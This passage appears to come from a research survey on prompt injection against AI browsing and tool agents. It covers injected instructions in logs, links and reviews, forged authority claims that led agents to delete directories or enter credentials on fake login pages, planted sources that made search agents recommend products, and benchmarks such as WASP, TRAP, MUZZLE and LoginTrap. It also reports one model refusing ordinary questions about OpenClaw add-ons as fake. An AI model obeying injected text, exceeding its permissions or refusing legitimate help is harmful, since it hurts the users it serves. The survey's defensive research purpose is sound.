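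Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) reports two attacks of this kind on Google's Gemini. The first involved Cloud Assist, which explains server logs to the people who run the servers. A log records each request, including the text that the visitor's software sends to identify itself. Tenable put an instruction in that text, and Cloud Assist later inserted a phishing link into its summary of the log. The attacker needed no account on the server. In response, Google stopped Cloud Assist from displaying clickable links in log summaries.

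The second attack used a feature that personalises Gemini's answers from the user's past searches. A malicious page made the visitor's browser send searches to Google, which entered the visitor's search history. Gemini then read them as the user's own searches and followed the instructions in them. This attack combines two of the routes, because a trusted service returned the attacker's text and attributed it to the user. Google withdrew the affected model.

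A later attack on Grafana, a monitoring tool with an AI assistant, also involved log entries. SecurityWeek reports that the attack started with a crafted path in a request and eventually sent data out in the address of an image. Grafana fixed the flaw but disputes its severity. According to daily.dev, the company says the attack needed considerable help from the user and that the assistant gave a warning, while Noma, the security company that found the flaw, says the attack ran silently.

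These cases make it plausible that an agent would trust a sentence repeated by the shop's search page. They don't show how often this would happen, because log readers and personalisation features handle text differently from browsing agents.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, from January 2026, demonstrates an injection through page content in a section headed "Reflected XSS for AI" (XSS is short for cross-site scripting). The researchers placed instructions in a text file on GitHub and in a PDF. An agent that read the text then claimed that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. Despite the heading, no site repeated anything from a link. Trail of Bits chose the name because the attack, like reflected XSS, turns data into instructions.

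### The agent's own words as confirmation

An agent can also create reflected input itself. Suppose a review claims that the manufacturer has recalled kettle A. The agent checks by typing "kettle A recall" into the shop's search box. The shop has no recall notice, but its results page has the heading "Results for kettle A recall" above a list of ordinary products. A careless agent could take the heading as a sign that the shop knows of a recall, and wrongly conclude that two sources support the reviewer's claim.

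This is an inference, as no study seems to have tested it. If it does happen, a defence that looks for instructions would miss it, because the text contains none. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) distinguishes attacks that make an agent take unauthorised actions from attacks that change the outcome of the user's task but not the task itself. A false confirmation would be of the second type. The agent's prompt normally includes a record of earlier steps, so the agent could notice that the heading repeats its own query, but it has no such record of who wrote a link.

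### Why the source is hard to establish

In CometJacking, the software presented the attacker's text as the user's command, so even a model that could perfectly separate trusted commands from untrusted data would have obeyed it. Writing about the attack in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, the security expert Schneier (2025) repeated his view that language models can't make this separation. His view is a good account of the danger when a model reads an address or a search page, but it doesn't fully explain CometJacking.

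The first route is the easiest to close because the software can detect whether text came from the keyboard or from a link, and it can wait for the user to press enter. Jordà recommends that browsers label each piece of text by origin and make users choose between opening an address and asking the agent something. But in the Atlas case, the user pastes the disguised instruction, so a browser that only separates typed or pasted text from clicked links would wrongly treat it as the user's own.

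A repeated search term is harder to separate from the site's own text. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* points out that a single page often mixes the site's own elements with untrusted text, often without a clear boundary. A customer review at least appears in the review section, but a search heading is part of the shop's own template, and only the search term inside it comes from someone else. Software could mark words that appear in both the address and the page as reflected, but the mark wouldn't show who wrote the link, because the same overlap occurs whenever a user searches for something.

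Trail of Bits treats the issue as one of movement between four trust zones: the agent's chat context, the outside servers that run the model, the websites the user visits, and the wider internet. It identifies four kinds of unwanted movement:

- An attacker's text enters the chat context.
- Private data from a website enters the chat context.
- Data from the chat context changes something on a website or in the browser, for example by logging the user in to an account.
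- Data from the chat context leaves in a request to an outside server.

The harm depends on which movements occur together. In most of the HashJack tests, only the first occurred, and the user got a false answer. CometJacking added the second and fourth, and private emails left the browser. Trail of Bits also demonstrated the third, by having an agent open a login link that silently signed the user in to an attacker's account. The attacker could then see anything the user entered.

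With reflected input, the attacker's text comes from elsewhere on the internet but reaches the agent through a website the user trusts. Isolation between sites, which Trail of Bits recommends, would therefore treat the shop's search page as the shop's content and might still let the attacker use the injected instruction to misuse the agent's access to the shop.

### How the companies responded

Companies disagreed about whether these findings were security flaws at all.

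| Finding | Product | Reported to the company | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt in a link (Tenable) | ChatGPT | 15 April 2025 | First fix incomplete; OpenAI announced further protections on 11 July |
| HashJack (Simonovich) | Comet | 30 July 2025 | Closed as "Not Applicable", then reopened and rated critical; final fix on 18 November |
| HashJack (Simonovich) | Copilot in Edge | 20 August 2025 | Fixed by 27 October |
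| HashJack (Simonovich) | Gemini in Chrome | 23 August 2025 | "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)"; still open on 25 November |
| CometJacking (LayerX) | Comet | 27 August 2025 | "Not Applicable" |
| Reprompt (Varonis) | Copilot Personal | August 2025 | Fixed by 13 January 2026 |
| Address bar (Jordà) | Atlas | No report listed; published on 24 October 2025, the day of discovery | None recorded |

The Reprompt dates come from Windows Central (2026). Google did not answer Hurley's request for comment on HashJack in *‘HashJack’ demo hides malicious instructions in URL*. One argument for Google's low severity rating is that Gemini took no action by itself in the tests and a user still had to believe the answer. However, the scams reported by Malwarebytes were effective because a false support number appeared on a bank's real website. Perplexity also changed its mind about HashJack after first marking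 the report "Not Applicable", which shows that such an initial response is weak evidence that a report was wrong.

Nearly all of these findings come from companies that sell security products or services, and most show that an attack worked but not how often. The fixes by OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity are stronger evidence, because a company has little reason to repair a fault that doesn't exist. CometJacking, the Atlas finding and the work by Trail of Bits have no such confirmation. Trail of Bits didn't name the products because the companies declined to coordinate disclosure. Several of the tested products have since changed, and ChatGPT and Copilot Personal were chat assistants, not browsing agents.

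### A comparison that would measure the effect

No benchmark seems to test reflected input separately. According to the summary in Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database*, *Prismata* defines the attack it studies as an attacker's text in reviews, posts, seller listings, advertisements or embedded content. This list doesn't include text returned from a link. *Prismata*'s tests use three attack templates on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, plus WASP and adaptive stress tests. *LoginTrap* groups earlier attacks by features such as whether the agent receives them as text or images, so an echoed search term would be grouped with any other text on the page.

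A controlled comparison would use two versions of the same shop page, one where the shop wrote a sentence itself and one where the page repeats that sentence from a link. The sentence's position and styling, the user's task and the model would stay the same.

If the two pages are identical and the model isn't shown the address, its prompt is the same both times, and any difference in compliance is due to chance. Testers would therefore need to vary the clues that could reveal the source. They could run both versions with and without the address, and with and without a heading such as "Results for" before the sentence. Putting the sentence in a customer review would show whether agents give more weight to what looks like the shop's own wording. To test false confirmation, testers could replace the instruction with a false claim and compare runs in which the agent types the search term with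 runs in which a link supplies it.

Testers should record more than the attack success rate. For example, they could ask the agent in separate runs who wrote the sentence. An agent that attributes it to the shop has misjudged the source, even if it ignores the instruction. Testers would also need many runs, because good models follow few crude injections. They would need about 1,100 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 2% and 4% at the usual 5% significance level.

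## Do claims of authority make agents comply?

When a shop's page repeats a search term, an agent may trust the text because it appears to come from the shop. An attacker can also explicitly claim the backing of the shop or someone else. The evidence that could confirm such a claim depends on whose authority it invokes.

| Whom the text invokes | What the kettle reviewer might claim | What could confirm it |
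|---|---|---|
| The system or developer | The agent's maker has updated it to prefer kettle B | The developer's part of the prompt, which a web page cannot edit |
| An administrator | The user's IT department has approved the purchase | The employer's own access settings |
| A compliance rule | Consumer law obliges AI assistants to recommend B | The text of the law |
| The site's owner | The shop's management requires the recommendation | The shop, for matters that it controls |
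| The user's earlier consent | The user has already agreed to buy B | The conversation, or the user |
| A reputable source | A testing laboratory rated B the safest kettle | The laboratory's own publications |

A claim about a reputable source gives the agent a reason to believe something, usually without ordering it to do anything. The agent then makes the recommendation by itself.

### Why text cannot prove rank

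Someone writing a product review can claim to be an administrator and include a job title or reference number, so these details don't help an agent tell that person from a real administrator. Other software checks a sender's identity with something the sender can't simply write, such as a login. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, applies the same reasoning to agents. The application decides which role label a message gets, but an attacker controls every word of the text inside it.

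A cryptographic signature only partly solves this. Leong built a check outside the model that admits a record to the agent's context only if it carries a valid signature. The check rejected all 750 forged, altered, reused or unsigned records, as designed. Leong also tested records that a trusted tool had signed but that contained an attacker's request to delete files. In 42 runs, the request named a folder where the agent's software already had permission to delete files, and the agent deleted files there in 31. The signature identified the tool that supplied the text, but not whether anyone with the authority to approve the request had done so. Similarly, a shop's web address identifies the site but not the author of a review on it.

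An agent has to accept some of the claims of authority it finds on a page. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a kettle, and the checkout page lists a phone number as required. The shop is entitled to make that claim because it decides what it needs to take an order, and the form will usually confirm the claim by rejecting an order without the number. But the page might also include a claim that the user has approved a two-year warranty, or that a security rule obliges the agent to email the card details to a support address. The shop can't decide what the user has agreed to, and nothing it writes should override a safety constraint against sending credentials to a third party.

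A reasonable policy is for agents to treat statements on a page as information about how the site works, which they can use to carry out the user's request, but never as permission to do something they weren't already allowed to do. Some cases are still hard, such as the fake licence fee in Zscaler's tests, which looked like an ordinary site requirement and which four models paid. A real shop might also require a date of birth, and the agent could believe that and still ask the user before giving it.

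### Explicit claims often fail

Leong tested explicit claims of authority on 46 models from six vendors, in a paper first published in August 2026 and heavily revised in October. The agents managed files rather than browsing the web, and had a stored memory and a tool that could delete a whole directory. One memory record was an instruction to preserve the directory, while a forged record, written as an official notice, was an order to delete it. The developer instructed the agent to consult its memory and did not forbid deletion. Leong ran the test at least 150 times per model and got usable results for 45 of the models.

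GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to delete the directory in all 150 runs with the forged claim. The claim explains only part of this, because in baseline runs without it, GPT-5.1 tried 36% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 62% and GPT-4.1-mini never. The tested Anthropic models made no attempt in over 2,400 trials. Newer models tended to resist better than older ones from the same vendor.

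Claiming a higher rank didn't help the attacker either. Leong tried five rising levels of authority on two models, with 30 runs per level on each, and none of the 300 runs succeeded. But this can't show whether rank affects a model that sometimes complies, because neither model ever did.

Another of Leong's experiments compares a false permission with a mere reason to act. The developer's instructions gave the agent read-only access, but the user asked for a deletion. Leong varied only the memory record and ran each version 50 times on each of three models.

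| Memory record | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely states that the agent's permissions are temporarily raised | 50 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gives an operational reason for the deletion, at equal length | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Forbids the deletion | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| No record | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

GPT-4.1-mini kept to its read-only rule until a record contained a claim that someone had lifted the rule. A reviewer could try the same thing on a shopping agent by writing that the user has switched off the rule about asking before buying. GPT-5.5's result is reassuring, but it covers only one wording of the claim.

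Less explicit framings worked better against several models, including one of Anthropic's. In a related control, the memory contained a casual request from a colleague, which gave a reason for the deletion but claimed no authority. All ten models attempted the deletion, each in between 71 and 150 of 150 runs, including both Claude models, which had never obeyed the forged official record. For six of the ten models, the casual request worked more often than the forged record. Nothing in this control forbade the deletion, so complying wasn't clearly wrong. Still, the results suggest that the Claude models had been refusing explicit claims of authority, not unverified text in memory generally.

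The overall rate depends heavily on what counts as a success. Leong also tested 50 differently worded claims on 29 models. The scoring rule fixed in advance counted only deletions that named the protected directory, and the average under it was 1.2%. The average rose to 12.9% when Leong also counted deletions of a folder containing that directory, and to 20.2% when any deletion counted. The 12.9% figure is probably closer to the real harm, because deleting a folder usually destroys what is inside it. However, Leong chose that measure after seeing the data, which is normally a reason for caution.

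A clear prohibition from the developer seems to help. Another test gave 15 models 50 new wordings and developer instructions that forbade deletion. The models attempted the deletion in 132 of 7,500 runs (1.8%), and GPT-4.1-mini accounted for 120 of those. The new wordings and a different message format may explain part of the low rate.

The first version of the paper reported that GPT-4.1-mini recognised the forgery in 98.7% of runs and carried out the deletion in 99.3%. Leong has withdrawn this claim. The keyword search used to count recognitions also matched phrases such as "no indication that this is a fabricated authority claim". Leong then reran ten models with an instruction to examine the record before acting. In 3,000 responses, the models attempted 509 deletions and expressed doubt about the claim in only 25 of them, so a model that obeys a forged claim has usually not recognised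 the forgery.

Telling a model to be suspicious can also cause false alarms. With the same kind of instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed suspicion about a harmless maintenance note in all 150 runs. An agent that reacted this way to every checkout page would not be very useful for shopping.

Leong is an independent researcher who has released no data or code with the paper, and nobody has replicated the results. Leong also accessed the models through a gateway that reports their names but can't prove which version answered. The broad contrast between models is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

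### Where claimed authority worked

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that false claims of authority could be very effective, though its agents didn't browse the web. Five agents, all running on the same model, operated a simulated nuclear power plant while an attacking model sent them messages, posing as managers, regulators, vendors and others. The attacker had up to ten turns and received a summary of the team's reaction after each one. An attack succeeded if the plant lost any of six critical safety functions, for example through an unsafe control action.

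Of the four families of strategy, impersonating authority worked best.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority spoofing | 37.8% | 54.2% |
| Gradual escalation | 29.2% | 50.3% |
| Urgency | 18.9% | 34.5% |
| Extracting hidden information | 9.0% | 10.6% |

The team's safety adviser, itself an agent, didn't reliably stop these attacks. In one configuration, adding it cut the attack success rate from 20.8% to 1.4% with GPT-5.4-mini, but the rate rose from 33.3% to 43.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5. There were only 72 sessions in each configuration, so that rise could easily be chance. However, in the logs, the Claude-based adviser approved many requests from false authorities that the GPT-based one rejected.

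Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, tested an attack that is closer to a claim by a site's owner. WebMCP is a new protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to an agent, so the agent can, for example, call a function to apply a coupon instead of looking for the button. The agents worked on a real browser page but used these tools instead of clicking through the site. The four tasks included a checkout with tools for viewing the cart, applying a coupon and paying. The attacker was assumed to control a script that the site had loaded from another company, such as an advertising supplier. The script added a tool that sent data to the attacker, with a description meant to persuade the agent to use it.

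Some tool descriptions carried a label marking the tool as mandatory, or as required by company policy or payment-card rules. These attacks succeeded 17% of the time on average: 18% with GPT-5.4, 32% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and never with Claude Opus 4.6. Descriptions that simply told the agent to call the tool before a normal step succeeded 59% of the time on average: 78% with GPT-5.4, 62% with Gemini and 38% with Claude. The paper describes some of its conditions inconsistently, so the label may not be the only difference between the two groups.

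A third version surrounded the instruction with over a thousand words about compliance standards. This worked 72% of the time with Gemini and 35% with GPT-5.4, but never in 40 runs with Claude. Official language seems to make some models more likely to comply and others less likely. With the plain descriptions, the agents still finished 81% of their tasks, so a shopper might receive the right kettle without knowing that the attacker had received the order details.

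### Why the results disagree

Whether an agent complies depends a good deal on the model. In Leong's permission test, GPT-4.1-mini always accepted the false claim and GPT-5.5 never did. Models also responded differently to the WebMCP labels.

But the choice of model can't fully explain the difference, because Claude Haiku 4.5 lost a safety function in over half of the authority attacks in *NRT-Bench*, yet never obeyed the attacker in Leong's tests of it. Those tests included conversations with several turns, so the number of turns isn't a full explanation either. However, Leong wrote those conversations in advance and asked for a single response, whereas the attacker in *NRT-Bench* could change its story in reply to an objection.

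In a second control room experiment, the researchers replayed 149 recorded attacks to four models, so the attacker could no longer respond to what the team did. Authority spoofing succeeded in 22.6% of sessions with GPT-5.4-mini and 16.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5. It succeeded in 12.9% with Gemma 4 and 6.5% with Qwen3.5, two open models against which urgency was more effective. The fall from 54.2% to 16.1% for Haiku suggests that adapting helps the attacker a lot. But the replay included only 31 authority attacks from a curated set, so part of the drop may come from which attacks the researchers chose.

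Plausibility probably also matters. Control-room operators take instructions from managers and regulators, so a false instruction resembles their normal work. A file assistant has less reason to expect to find an official order to wipe a directory in its memory, especially next to a record that tells it to preserve that directory. A tool described as the usual step before payment fits a checkout better than one labelled as mandatory. This explanation is an inference, because none of these studies varied plausibility by itself. The studies also measured different kinds of failure, since a plant can lose a safety function through several bad decisions, while a file agent fails with one deletion.

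### From commands to social engineering

The email that OpenAI published shows how an attacker can make a claim of authority plausible. Early injections, such as orders added to a Wikipedia article, just told AI readers what to do. This email opened with pleasantries and mentioned last Thursday's meeting. It then listed routine jobs, such as finalising job descriptions and checking a budget, before claiming that the reader's assistant had "full authorization" to send an employee's details to a compliance system.

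The user's own request also made the attack easier. The user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that could supply information about the process for new employees, so looking up an employee in a compliance system seemed to be part of the job. Although ChatGPT was reading a mailbox rather than web pages, a shopping agent told to check every source on kettle B would be in a similar position.

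The 50% success rate that OpenAI reports applies only to that request. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts it made, and it gives no results for a version without the authorisation claim. So the figure shows that the whole email was persuasive, but not how much the claim of authority contributed. OpenAI compares an agent in this position to a customer-service worker, who will sometimes believe a customer's false story about a missing refund.

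### Believing a false authority

The customer-service worker in this comparison believed a false statement and then followed the company's normal refund policy, rather than obeying an order from the customer. An agent fails in the same way if it recommends kettle B because it believes a review's false claim that a laboratory found kettle A to be a fire hazard.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 models for this kind of failure, using 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology. The agents searched through a test system that mixed planted results with real ones. They read the results but didn't navigate websites. An attack succeeded if the final answer recommended the attacker's product or service.

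In one version, the researchers replaced the top result with a page from an invented institution with fabricated credentials. The page succeeded 14.2% of the time on average, with rates from zero to 27.3% depending on the model. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 18.2%. Adding a review that cited the institution, and a forum post that cited both, raised the average to 37.2%. The three pages looked like independent sources, but the review and the forum post both relied on the invented institution.

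In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, extra copies of the same institutional page made almost no difference. When the planted pages looked like independent sources that agreed with one another, the success rate rose from 39% with one page to 77% with three. Someone promoting kettle B could therefore gain more from a fake test report, a fake news item and a fake forum thread than from three copies of the same report.

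The study also compares orders with false evidence, using text hidden in parts of a page that software extracts but visitors don't see. On Gemini 3 Flash, orders worked for one question out of 44 (2.3%), while false evidence for the same product worked for eight (18.2%). Most other models resisted both, and the averages across all 13 models were 0.3% for orders and 2.4% for false evidence, so the large gap comes mainly from a single model. Still, training a model to ignore orders from web pages wouldn't necessarily protect it from false evidence on the same pages.

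These rates apply once the attacker has got the planted pages into the top results, which is difficult on a real search engine. GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each attack had succeeded, although it was also one of the models tested. A different judge agreed with it on every case in a sample.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended a planted product in the main test, but a smaller experiment suggests that its caution can go too far, a problem that testers would miss if they counted only successful attacks. Chen and colleagues asked it and GPT-5.4-mini ten questions about add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. With only genuine search results, Claude answered none of the questions usefully, and in eight cases it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly. When three planted sources promoted an invented add-on, Claude refused again, while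 GPT-5.4-mini gave the command to install it every time.

### Does a tool result carry extra weight?

Browsing agents usually receive web pages as tool output, so it matters whether models trust text more when it comes from a tool. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested this on Claude Opus 5 with a deliberately simple task and no web access. The model had to give the colour code assigned to an item, or abstain if it lacked enough information. Bronder planted a wrong code in different parts of the conversation and counted how often the model answered with it.

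The model adopted the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when a tool result contained it, and in none of 22 when an earlier message from the assistant did. A repeat four days later gave 7 of 24 and 0 of 24. At first, this difference seemed to show that appearing in a tool result gave the code authority, but the comparison was weak because nothing had told the model to use the earlier message as a source.

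Bronder ran a third study with a fairer comparison. The user announced two records in advance and told the model to inspect both. One then arrived as a tool result and the other as plain text in the same message. The model adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result, and in 60 of 60 when it was in the plain text. Plain text was therefore enough once the user had pointed to it. Both rates were so close to the maximum that the study can't show whether a tool result adds any influence in less favourable conditions.

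The wrong answers weren't very unreasonable, since the model had no other evidence about the code. Abstaining would have been safer, but a warning didn't reliably make the model abstain. In one version of the first study, a field in the tool result marked the information as unchecked, and the model still adopted the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials. When the record was correct, the model used it in only 3 of 12 trials in this version, compared with 11 of 12 without the extra fields. The extra fields made the model abstain more often but didn't make it better at avoiding false information.

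Giving the model a way to check the answer made a much bigger difference. In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a tool that looked up the true code. The model used it in all 144 conversations and never gave a wrong code, even in the 96 where one had been planted. This run also used different instructions, so the tool may not account for the whole improvement.

A user who asks an agent to read a product page has pointed to that page as a source, much as Bronder's user did with the records. The agent then needs a way to check the page's claims against evidence that the page's author doesn't control. For the fire-hazard claim, it could look for the report on the laboratory's own website. A forum post that cites the review would add no evidence, and neither would other posts that cite that post.

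## What do tests on simulated websites find?

Most of the experiments on false authority involved file systems, a simulated control room or single questions. To test browsing agents on websites, researchers usually build a copy of a site, where they can plant an instruction and let the agent act on it without spending anyone's money.

### How to build a scenario

The kettle example contains everything that such a test requires.

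1. A working copy of the site. The shop runs on the researchers' own machines, with a search box, a basket and a checkout, but with invented customers. The researchers reset it before every run.
2. A legitimate task. The user asks the agent to buy the better of kettles A and B.
3. An injection point where an outsider could really write. A customer review qualifies, while the shop's own template doesn't.
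4. A goal for the attacker, such as an order for kettle B.
5. A check of the final state. After the run, a program looks in the shop's records for an order for B, whatever the agent claims to have done.

How far a result applies to the real web depends largely on where in a page the attacker can add content. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) let the attacker write only reviews, ratings and seller-supplied product details. They argue that a test in which the attacker can rewrite any part of a page measures a threat that no real reviewer poses. Other researchers let the attacker add pop-ups and buttons, which few shops would let a customer post.

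Researchers also check the outcome in different ways. In *ANGLER*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) use three programs to check whether the agent completed the user's task, whether the attacker's goal is met at the end of the run, and whether the agent caused harm and then undid it. Before each run, they confirm that the attacker's goal isn't already met. Wang and colleagues instead have GPT-5 judge each run from the agent's actions and the final state. GPT-5 agreed with human reviewers on attack success in 91% of the runs they compared.

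Testers also need to run each task without the injection. An agent that buys kettle B in 40% of runs with the hostile review might buy it just as often without it. In one small experiment by Wang and colleagues, agents choosing between three packs of Diet Pepsi picked the 15-can pack in 10% of runs. When the researchers added false promotional claims to that pack's picture and changed nothing else, the figure rose to 77%.

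Comparing an attacked run with a run without one also shows how much the attack harms the user's task. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, agents completed 62% of users' tasks with no attack and 44% with an adaptive attacker, so roughly two-thirds of the failures under attack would probably have happened anyway.

### Starting the attacker's task and finishing it

The agents in *WASP* date from 2025 or earlier, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest. Evtimov and colleagues thought that earlier tests used unrealistic scenarios, gave the attacker too much power or covered only one step. In their test, *WASP*, the user's request is harmless, and the attacker can only plant text where an outsider could plausibly write it. For the attack to succeed, the agent has to carry out the attacker's goal from start to finish by clicking and typing. Syros, Rose and colleagues say in *MUZZLE*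 that the *WASP* researchers chose the page and position of each injection by hand, wrote the injections themselves and didn't revise them after a failure.

*WASP*'s highest figure, 86%, includes attacks that the agents began to follow but often couldn't complete. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) gives *WASP*'s attack success rates as 16% to 86% without making this clear.

An agent that fails to carry out an injected instruction through lack of skill hasn't resisted it, because a more capable agent might succeed. Lack of skill can also keep an agent from reaching the instruction. Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on Browser Use from four starting points. The attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs that started at the shop's home page and 97.2% of runs that started at the injected instruction. The records suggest that the gap came from agents that went wrong on the way to the instruction,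 rather than from agents that read it and refused. Wang and colleagues therefore regard their success rates as a lower bound for more capable agents.

That conclusion assumes that agents become more skilled without becoming more resistant. The rates could fall if developers also train models to resist injections, and Huang and colleagues found much lower rates for the newest models they tested.

### Attacks that resemble the user's task

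Wang and colleagues tested four agents on a copy of an online shop from WebArena. They wrote 22 attack templates, adapted each to 12 product categories and ran every case three times on each agent, for 3,168 runs in total. Each agent paired one of two programs, Browser Use or NanoBrowser, with one of two models, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Attacks through page content succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs. NanoBrowser had the lowest rate of the four agents with GPT-5 and the highest with Gemini, while Browser Use had nearly the same rate with both models (53% and 54%). A developer therefore can't predict a product's risk from tests of the model alone. For comparison, the researchers also put the attacker's text directly into the user's instruction, which worked 77% to 92% of the time. A link that fills in the user's prompt would give an attacker much the same advantage, although the test used no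 links.

An attack can succeed without disrupting the user's task. Attacks aimed at the user, such as inducing a purchase or leaking an address, succeeded about half the time, but the user's task went seriously wrong in only 19% of runs. A shopper could receive a good kettle and never learn that an attacker had chosen it. Attacks aimed at sellers, such as distorting reviews or maliciously cancelling orders, succeeded slightly more often (57% to 60%) and disrupted the task about twice as often.

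Attacks worked most often when the attacker's goal was close to the user's request. When the injection promoted a product in the category the user wanted, it worked in 71% of runs on Browser Use and 79% on NanoBrowser. Promoting kettle B to someone who already wants a kettle is an attack of this kind. For a product in a different category, the rates fell to 31% and 28%. When the attacker wanted something other than a purchase, the rate was 6% on Browser Use but still 28% on NanoBrowser. These results support the idea, which the studies of authority only suggested, that an instruction works better when it resembles the agent's normal work.

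Some agents seem sensitive to contradictions within a page. The researchers paired a negative review containing an instruction to cancel an order with either a low or a high rating. GPT-5 agents complied in 56% of runs when the rating was low, matching the review, and in 19% when it was high. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents complied in 86% of runs with either rating. Checking the rating would offer little protection in practice, because whoever writes the review also chooses the rating.

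In the purchase tasks, the user had authorised payment in advance and, as in Zscaler's payment test, had no chance to refuse.

The WebArena tests in *Prismata*, from July 2026, cover what the paper calls cross-site prompting, meaning attacks through content such as reviews and advertisements. *Computer use*, a page in Promptfoo's security database, names the three attack templates as Shortcut, Fake Completion and Ignore Instruction, and lists seven models, from the small Qwen 3 8B to GPT-5.4. Because *Prismata* presents a defence, it is more relevant to system design than to how often undefended agents fail.

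### Does persuasion work on agents?

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bases its injections on seven principles from research on how people persuade one another. An attacker might claim authority or say that others have already complied (social proof). The other principles are consistency, reciprocity, scarcity, liking and unity (a shared identity). The researchers combined each principle with each of five techniques for manipulating language models, such as supplying ready-made reasoning steps. They inserted the resulting 35 templates into 18 tasks on copies of six sites, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn.

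An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked the attacker's link or button. Almost any agent can manage one click, so this measure largely avoids the problem of agents that accept the attacker's goal but can't complete it.

| Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
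| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest attack success rate, but it completed only 22% of tasks on clean pages, so it may have failed to reach many of the injections. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and was also the best at its tasks, which is much stronger evidence of resistance. Across all models, agents used up their limit of 35 steps in 639 of the 3,780 runs after meeting injected text, apparently because they kept repeating the same actions. An attacker can therefore waste the user's time even if the agent never clicks where the attacker wants.

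Claims of authority, one of seven persuasion principles tested, worked about as often as the average injection. They accounted for 130 of the 948 successful attacks and succeeded in about 24% of their 540 runs. Social proof (32%) and consistency (31%) did best, and unity (18%) did worst, with 540 runs each. But results varied by model, and authority was the most effective principle against DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The tests can't show whether claiming authority works better than a plain instruction, because every template used one of the seven principles.

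The models tested were much more likely to click a button than a link. In a direct comparison on one email task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 clicked a button in 46% of runs and a link in 6%, and the two other models showed similar gaps. In the main test, 77 of the 80 successful attacks on GPT-5 used a button. Many websites strip buttons out of reviews and messages, so an outsider who could post only text and links might have had very little success against GPT-5.

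An injection's position also affected how often it succeeded. On the copy of LinkedIn, three open models checked whether a job candidate had the right to work in the EU. An injection in the profile's "About" section succeeded in over half of runs, while one in a random post succeeded in 4% or fewer.

Attacks also succeeded more often after small wording changes that fitted the injection to the user's task. On the calendar site, the average success rate rose from 3% to 19% when the injection mentioned the user's event instead of "the content". For GPT-5, the rate rose only from 3% to 6%, which is one more click in 35 runs per version.

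Attacks that worked on GPT-5 usually worked on weaker models too. On average, 82.5% of them succeeded against each of the other models, compared with 39% of the attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1. An attacker who doesn't know which agent will read the page could therefore develop an injection against a strong model and expect it to work on many others.

### Attackers that learn from failure

A real attacker can revise an attack after it fails, which tests with a fixed set of templates don't capture. Researchers have begun to automate these revisions.

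MUZZLE, a system built by Syros and colleagues, first runs the agent on a harmless task and records which parts of each page the agent uses. It then picks a promising spot, writes an injection for it and tries the wording on the agent's underlying model before starting a full run. MUZZLE rewrites the injection if the agent ignores it, and moves it if the text never reached the model. To develop an attack, the attacker has to observe the traffic between an agent and its model, which they can do by running a copy of the agent on their own computer. Planting the finished injection requires only an ordinary account on the site.

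The main target was Browser Use with GPT-4o, an old model by 2026 standards. The researchers tested 11 combinations of user task and attacker's goal on simulated sites, five times each. The agent adopted the attacker's goal in 43 of the 55 runs and completed it in 18. These figures measure how often a persistent attacker succeeded, not the chance that a single injection works, because MUZZLE could revise an attack several times. Across all the models and agent programs in the study, MUZZLE found 44 attacks that worked from start to finish.

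Some attacks failed through incompetence and others through resistance. In four of five runs, the agent tried to set up a webhook that would have let the attacker eavesdrop on a code repository but never finished, which Syros and colleagues attribute to the long form it had to fill in. GPT-4o often abandoned the attack when it reached an explicitly destructive action, such as deleting something, which is closer to real resistance.

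GPT-4o hesitated to leak passwords when an instruction openly told it to, so MUZZLE presented a fake login page as a verification step that the user's task required. The agent typed in the user's name and password in four out of five runs.

*LoginTrap* (August 2026) examines the same trick on a larger scale. The attacker controls a copy of a real web page, as in phishing, and adds a pop-up with a reason to log in and a button that leads to a false login page. The pop-up also has a close button, so the agent can carry on without logging in. A language model writes the reason to suit the page, and two stand-in models predict whether an agent would act on it. Versions that fail are revised. The attacker never learns the user's task or sees how the real agent responds.

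The researchers tested Browser Use with four models on 80 pages and 1,175 tasks. On average, agents went to the false login page in 93% of tasks and entered private information in 86%. The information was fictional, and the researchers had given it to the agents along with the task. In a second test, with GPT-4o in three different agent programs, the average was 79%.

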